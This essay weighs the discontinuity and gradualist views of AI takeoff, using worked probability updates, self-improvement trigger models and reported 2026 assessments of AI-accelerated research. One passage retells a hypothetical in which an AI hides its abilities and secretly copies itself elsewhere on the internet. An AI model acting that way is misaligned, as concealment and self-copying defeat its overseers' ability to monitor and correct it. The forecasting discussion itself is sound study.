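The core claim of the discontinuity view is that progress becomes sudden once AI passes the trigger. It is often accompanied by the claim that AI produces little of economic value before then. An industry that reportedly earns over $100 billion a year contradicts any strong form of this second claim. It doesn't show what happens after the trigger, so the test of the core claim is postponed until then.

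Still, the failed prediction somewhat weakens the core claim, because anyone who believed both claims had tied part of their confidence in a jump to that prediction.

### What the core claim loses

The probabilities in this example are invented. Someone starts with 50% on the core claim and 50% on the gradualist view. Of the 50% on the core claim, they give 60% to the version that includes the added claim and 40% to the core claim alone. Useful AI had a 5% chance of appearing if both claims are true, 70% if only the core claim is true, and 90% if the gradualists are right.

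| View | Before | Chance of useful AI | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core claim with added claim | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2.5% |
| Core claim alone | 20% | 0.7 | 0.14 | 23.1% |
| Gradualist view | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 74.4% |

The total probability of the core claim falls from 50% to about 26%. It would fall to about 41% if the same person had put only 10% of their belief in a jump on the added claim, to 44% if they had put none of it there, and to 5% if they had put all of it there.

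The loss therefore depends on what people originally predicted, and what they wrote at the time is a better guide to that than their memories. Someone who put 60% on the added claim but now remembers putting 10% on it will end up 15 points too confident in a jump. Yudkowsky's 2008 texts make the core claim without the added one, and by 2021 he expected world output to stay on trend while allowing for useful products. He seems to have assigned a high probability to a weak version of the added claim, which hasn't failed yet, and a much lower one to the strong version.

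Useful AI also counts less against the core claim as it becomes less surprising. After the update in the table, only about a tenth of the person's remaining belief in a jump depends on the added claim. A second, independent surprise of the same kind would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2.9 for the first. Moving such a person much further would require evidence about the trigger itself.

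### The case for waiting

In a LessWrong discussion from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, one commenter said that people had always expected the jump to come when AI could do AI research and improve itself. The commenter found the smoothness of progress so far mildly surprising, but knew of nobody who had made particularly strong predictions about that period. Another participant added that there was hardly any evidence about how fast recursive self-improvement would go, since it wasn't possible yet.

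If a chemist predicts that a mixture will explode at 300 degrees, the fact that it hasn't exploded at 200 doesn't prove her wrong. If she also predicted that it would stay cold until then, and it is already warm, she has made a mistake about the chemistry, but the mixture could still explode at 300.

Yudkowsky's writing supports this defence. In his 2021 comments, published with Christiano, he listed recursive self-improvement separately from his other reasons for doubting that precursors would have much effect. He imagined a laboratory using an AI in a dozen internal experiments, including tentative help with building smaller AIs. The laboratory then sets the next generation to work on itself, is excited by the result and gives it ten times as many chips. That AI builds a deeply general one, which hides its abilities and secretly builds a version of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky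 warned that this was only one possibility. But in this story AI already helps with research before the deeply general one appears, and the laboratory could have been selling it during that time.

The commenter also made predictions that could fail. They would have taken a 2 to 1 bet that Christiano's main forecasts about takeoff wouldn't come true, though they admitted it is awkward to settle a bet about the end of the world. They expected automated AI research to widen the gap between AI's capabilities and its economic value, and said they would be surprised, though not very, if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster.

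Calling smooth progress "mildly surprising" is a bigger concession than it sounds. If that means the commenter had given smooth progress a 35% chance, and gradualists had given it 90%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.6 in favor of gradualism. Someone who started with 50% credence in the discontinuity view would drop to 28%, nearly as far as in the table.

Others in the discussion thought that people on Yudkowsky's side had expectations they hadn't written down. One participant said the world was already strategically different from what most people had imagined in 2010, because AI would clearly have a significant presence by the time self-improvement began. The participant argued that Yudkowsky and his allies had at least implicitly imagined a smaller presence, since otherwise they and Christiano would have talked past each other less. Such unwritten expectations should also be included in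 the calculation, although nobody can look them up.

### A trigger that can always move later

The main danger in postponing the test is that defenders of the view can keep postponing it. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code and no jump follows, a defender can say that the trigger was always AI that has research ideas. If AI then has good ideas, the trigger becomes AI that runs whole projects, and after that, AI that runs the laboratory without humans. Each step sounds reasonable, but a defender who takes all of them has a theory that no evidence can test before a world-ending catastrophe.

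Whether the view has been refuted or is still untested depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR (2026) point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's capabilities to its further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that needs no humans. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began some time ago and no jump followed, so the view's core claim has already failed. The claim remains untested if the strictest definition is used.

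Moving the trigger ought to cost something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender gives equal chances to the jump starting at each of four points:

- when AI writes most of the code;
- when AI doubles the speed of research;
- when AI completes research projects alone;
- when AI replaces the last human researcher.

If AI passes two of these points without a jump, half of the defender's predictions have failed. A defender who began with 50% confidence in the view should fall to 33%, and to 20% after a third point passes without a jump. A defender who stays at 50% is claiming to have always expected the jump at the last point, which is a reasonable position if they wrote it down beforehand.

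There may also be no sharp trigger. A participant in the same discussion couldn't imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99% of their work and AI doing all of it. They guessed that AI was already closer to automating 20% of it than 1%. By Amdahl's law, automating 20% of the work can make the whole at most 1.25 times as fast, but at 99.99% the limit is 10,000 times.

A laboratory working thousands of times faster than before would have gone through its takeoff well before the last human left. This weakens any version of the core claim in which takeoff requires full automation. A jump is still possible, because AI's share of the work might go from 90% to nearly 100% in a few weeks. In the threshold model, small, ordinary improvements can also take AI past the critical point without anyone noticing at the time.

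Gradualists can also make their view impossible to refute. Yudkowsky guaranteed in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, somebody would be able to point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed the final one. If any such system counts as a precursor, even a fast takeoff fits the gradualist view. Christiano's doubling test prevents this by specifying how much output must grow beforehand. The core claim needs an equally definite test.

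### What would make the postponement fair

Postponing the test is legitimate if the view's defenders specify the trigger before AI reaches it, choose a measure that others can check, and say which result would count as failure.

The best available definition of a trigger comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid the disputed term and ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model it happens when:

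a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of finding new improvements when existing algorithms get 1% more efficient. It is usually well below 1 because the easy ideas are found first. The number b is the percentage change in that rate when AI gets 1% more capable, and c is the percentage increase in AI's capabilities when algorithms get 1% more efficient.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress gradually slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips. If b rises to 1.4 because AI has become a better researcher, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. The total plays the same role as k in the threshold model, with the advantage that economists can try to estimate its parts.

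This condition is useful as a trigger because it doesn't depend on any particular task or kind of AI. But meeting it doesn't guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that the numbers can change as AI improves, so a shortage of chips, data or human judgement could end the acceleration. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at the kind of optimisation that helps AI research without getting much better at anything else, in which case a jump in the laboratory would have little effect outside it. Defenders of the core claim should specify whether they mean a jump in narrow or broad capabilities.

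Proponents of the discontinuity view should also say how long to wait after the trigger. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Six years is long enough for world output to complete a four-year doubling, so takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's definition even after AI passes the trigger.

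The speed of progress alone is a poor measure of whether AI has passed the trigger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, much like k, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, a laboratory's number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. A laboratory can also progress rapidly while its number stays below 1, for instance by buying more chips.

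An outsider would therefore need to know what goes into the research as well as what comes out. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to share figures on how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and chips, and what fraction of technical advances AI produces.

The result that counts as failure is the hardest part to settle, because gradualists also expect progress to accelerate once AI does the research. In Christiano's series of shortening doublings, research takes ten and a half months to go from twice its original speed to sixteen times. A discontinuity theorist could predict less than three months for the same change. Suppose that people who believe the core claim give this an 80% chance and gradualists give it 10%. The two people from the earlier example, now at 26% and 41%, would move as follows:

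| Time from 2 times to 16 times the old speed | Person now at 26% | Person now at 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than three months | 73% | 85% |
| Longer | 7% | 14% |

They would learn far more from either result than they did from useful AI. In both cases, the person who bet on the added claim stays behind the other person, so postponing the test doesn't cancel the earlier loss. If research never reaches sixteen times its old speed, Christiano's series has failed too.

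### Has AI reached the trigger?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 15% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 4.0, while a 9% gain multiplies it by about 2.4.

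By this estimate, AI hadn't reached the trigger in September 2026. But the 9% is a rough figure based on how much engineers reportedly gain from AI, and the paper finds ample evidence that it has been rising. In their July note, the two METR researchers, who also co-wrote the paper, called the calibration very loose. They didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

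Anthropic set a different threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra chips or other inputs. The current version of the policy took effect in July 2026, so Anthropic set this threshold only a few months before people began arguing about whether AI had reached it.

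On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the research pace.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR had spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already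 crossed its threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In its latest system card, the company said that using the model internally did not double the pace of research. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's own estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 alternative fits to the data gave a doubling or more.

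A day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock-market listing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Within a week, people looking at much the same evidence gave three different answers about a threshold that Anthropic had fixed in advance. They disagreed partly because the wording, "observe or expect", lets a forecast count. That makes sense for a safety rule, which should take effect early, but a test of the core claim would have to use observations only.

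Researchers think AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If the true speedup is 1.88 times, AI's share would raise the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could show competitors how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who complained that the report "is missing too much". The complaint is fair, and the gaps are just as much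 a problem for anyone who cites the report in favour of a jump.

### Fast progress that both views expect

Cotra argues that if AI progress overall has doubled in pace, researchers must be working much faster. Progress depends on chips as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

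Cotra says that if this speedup feeds back on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her figures, researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress, because bottlenecks absorb much of the gain. So far, AI progress has sped up without a sudden jump. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic's capability scores now fit a change of slope better than the one-time jump the company had reported earlier.

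Very fast AI progress in 2027 wouldn't settle the dispute by itself, because if Anthropic's doubling is the first in Christiano's series, the gradualist sketch also leads to an explosion within about a year. The two views would differ on whether the explosion came as a series of ever-shorter doublings or as one abrupt step, so a fair test has to define "sudden" numerically.

Christiano now takes seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff in 2027. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, world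 output would not have time to double over four years first, and he would be wrong by his own test.

Forecasts with dates limit how long the test can be postponed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and the researcher Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. If it happens, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by more than 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. But such a forecast tests the date as well as the core claim. If AI still can't do research without human help in 2029, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the date, but the core claim will remain untested because its trigger won't have occurred.
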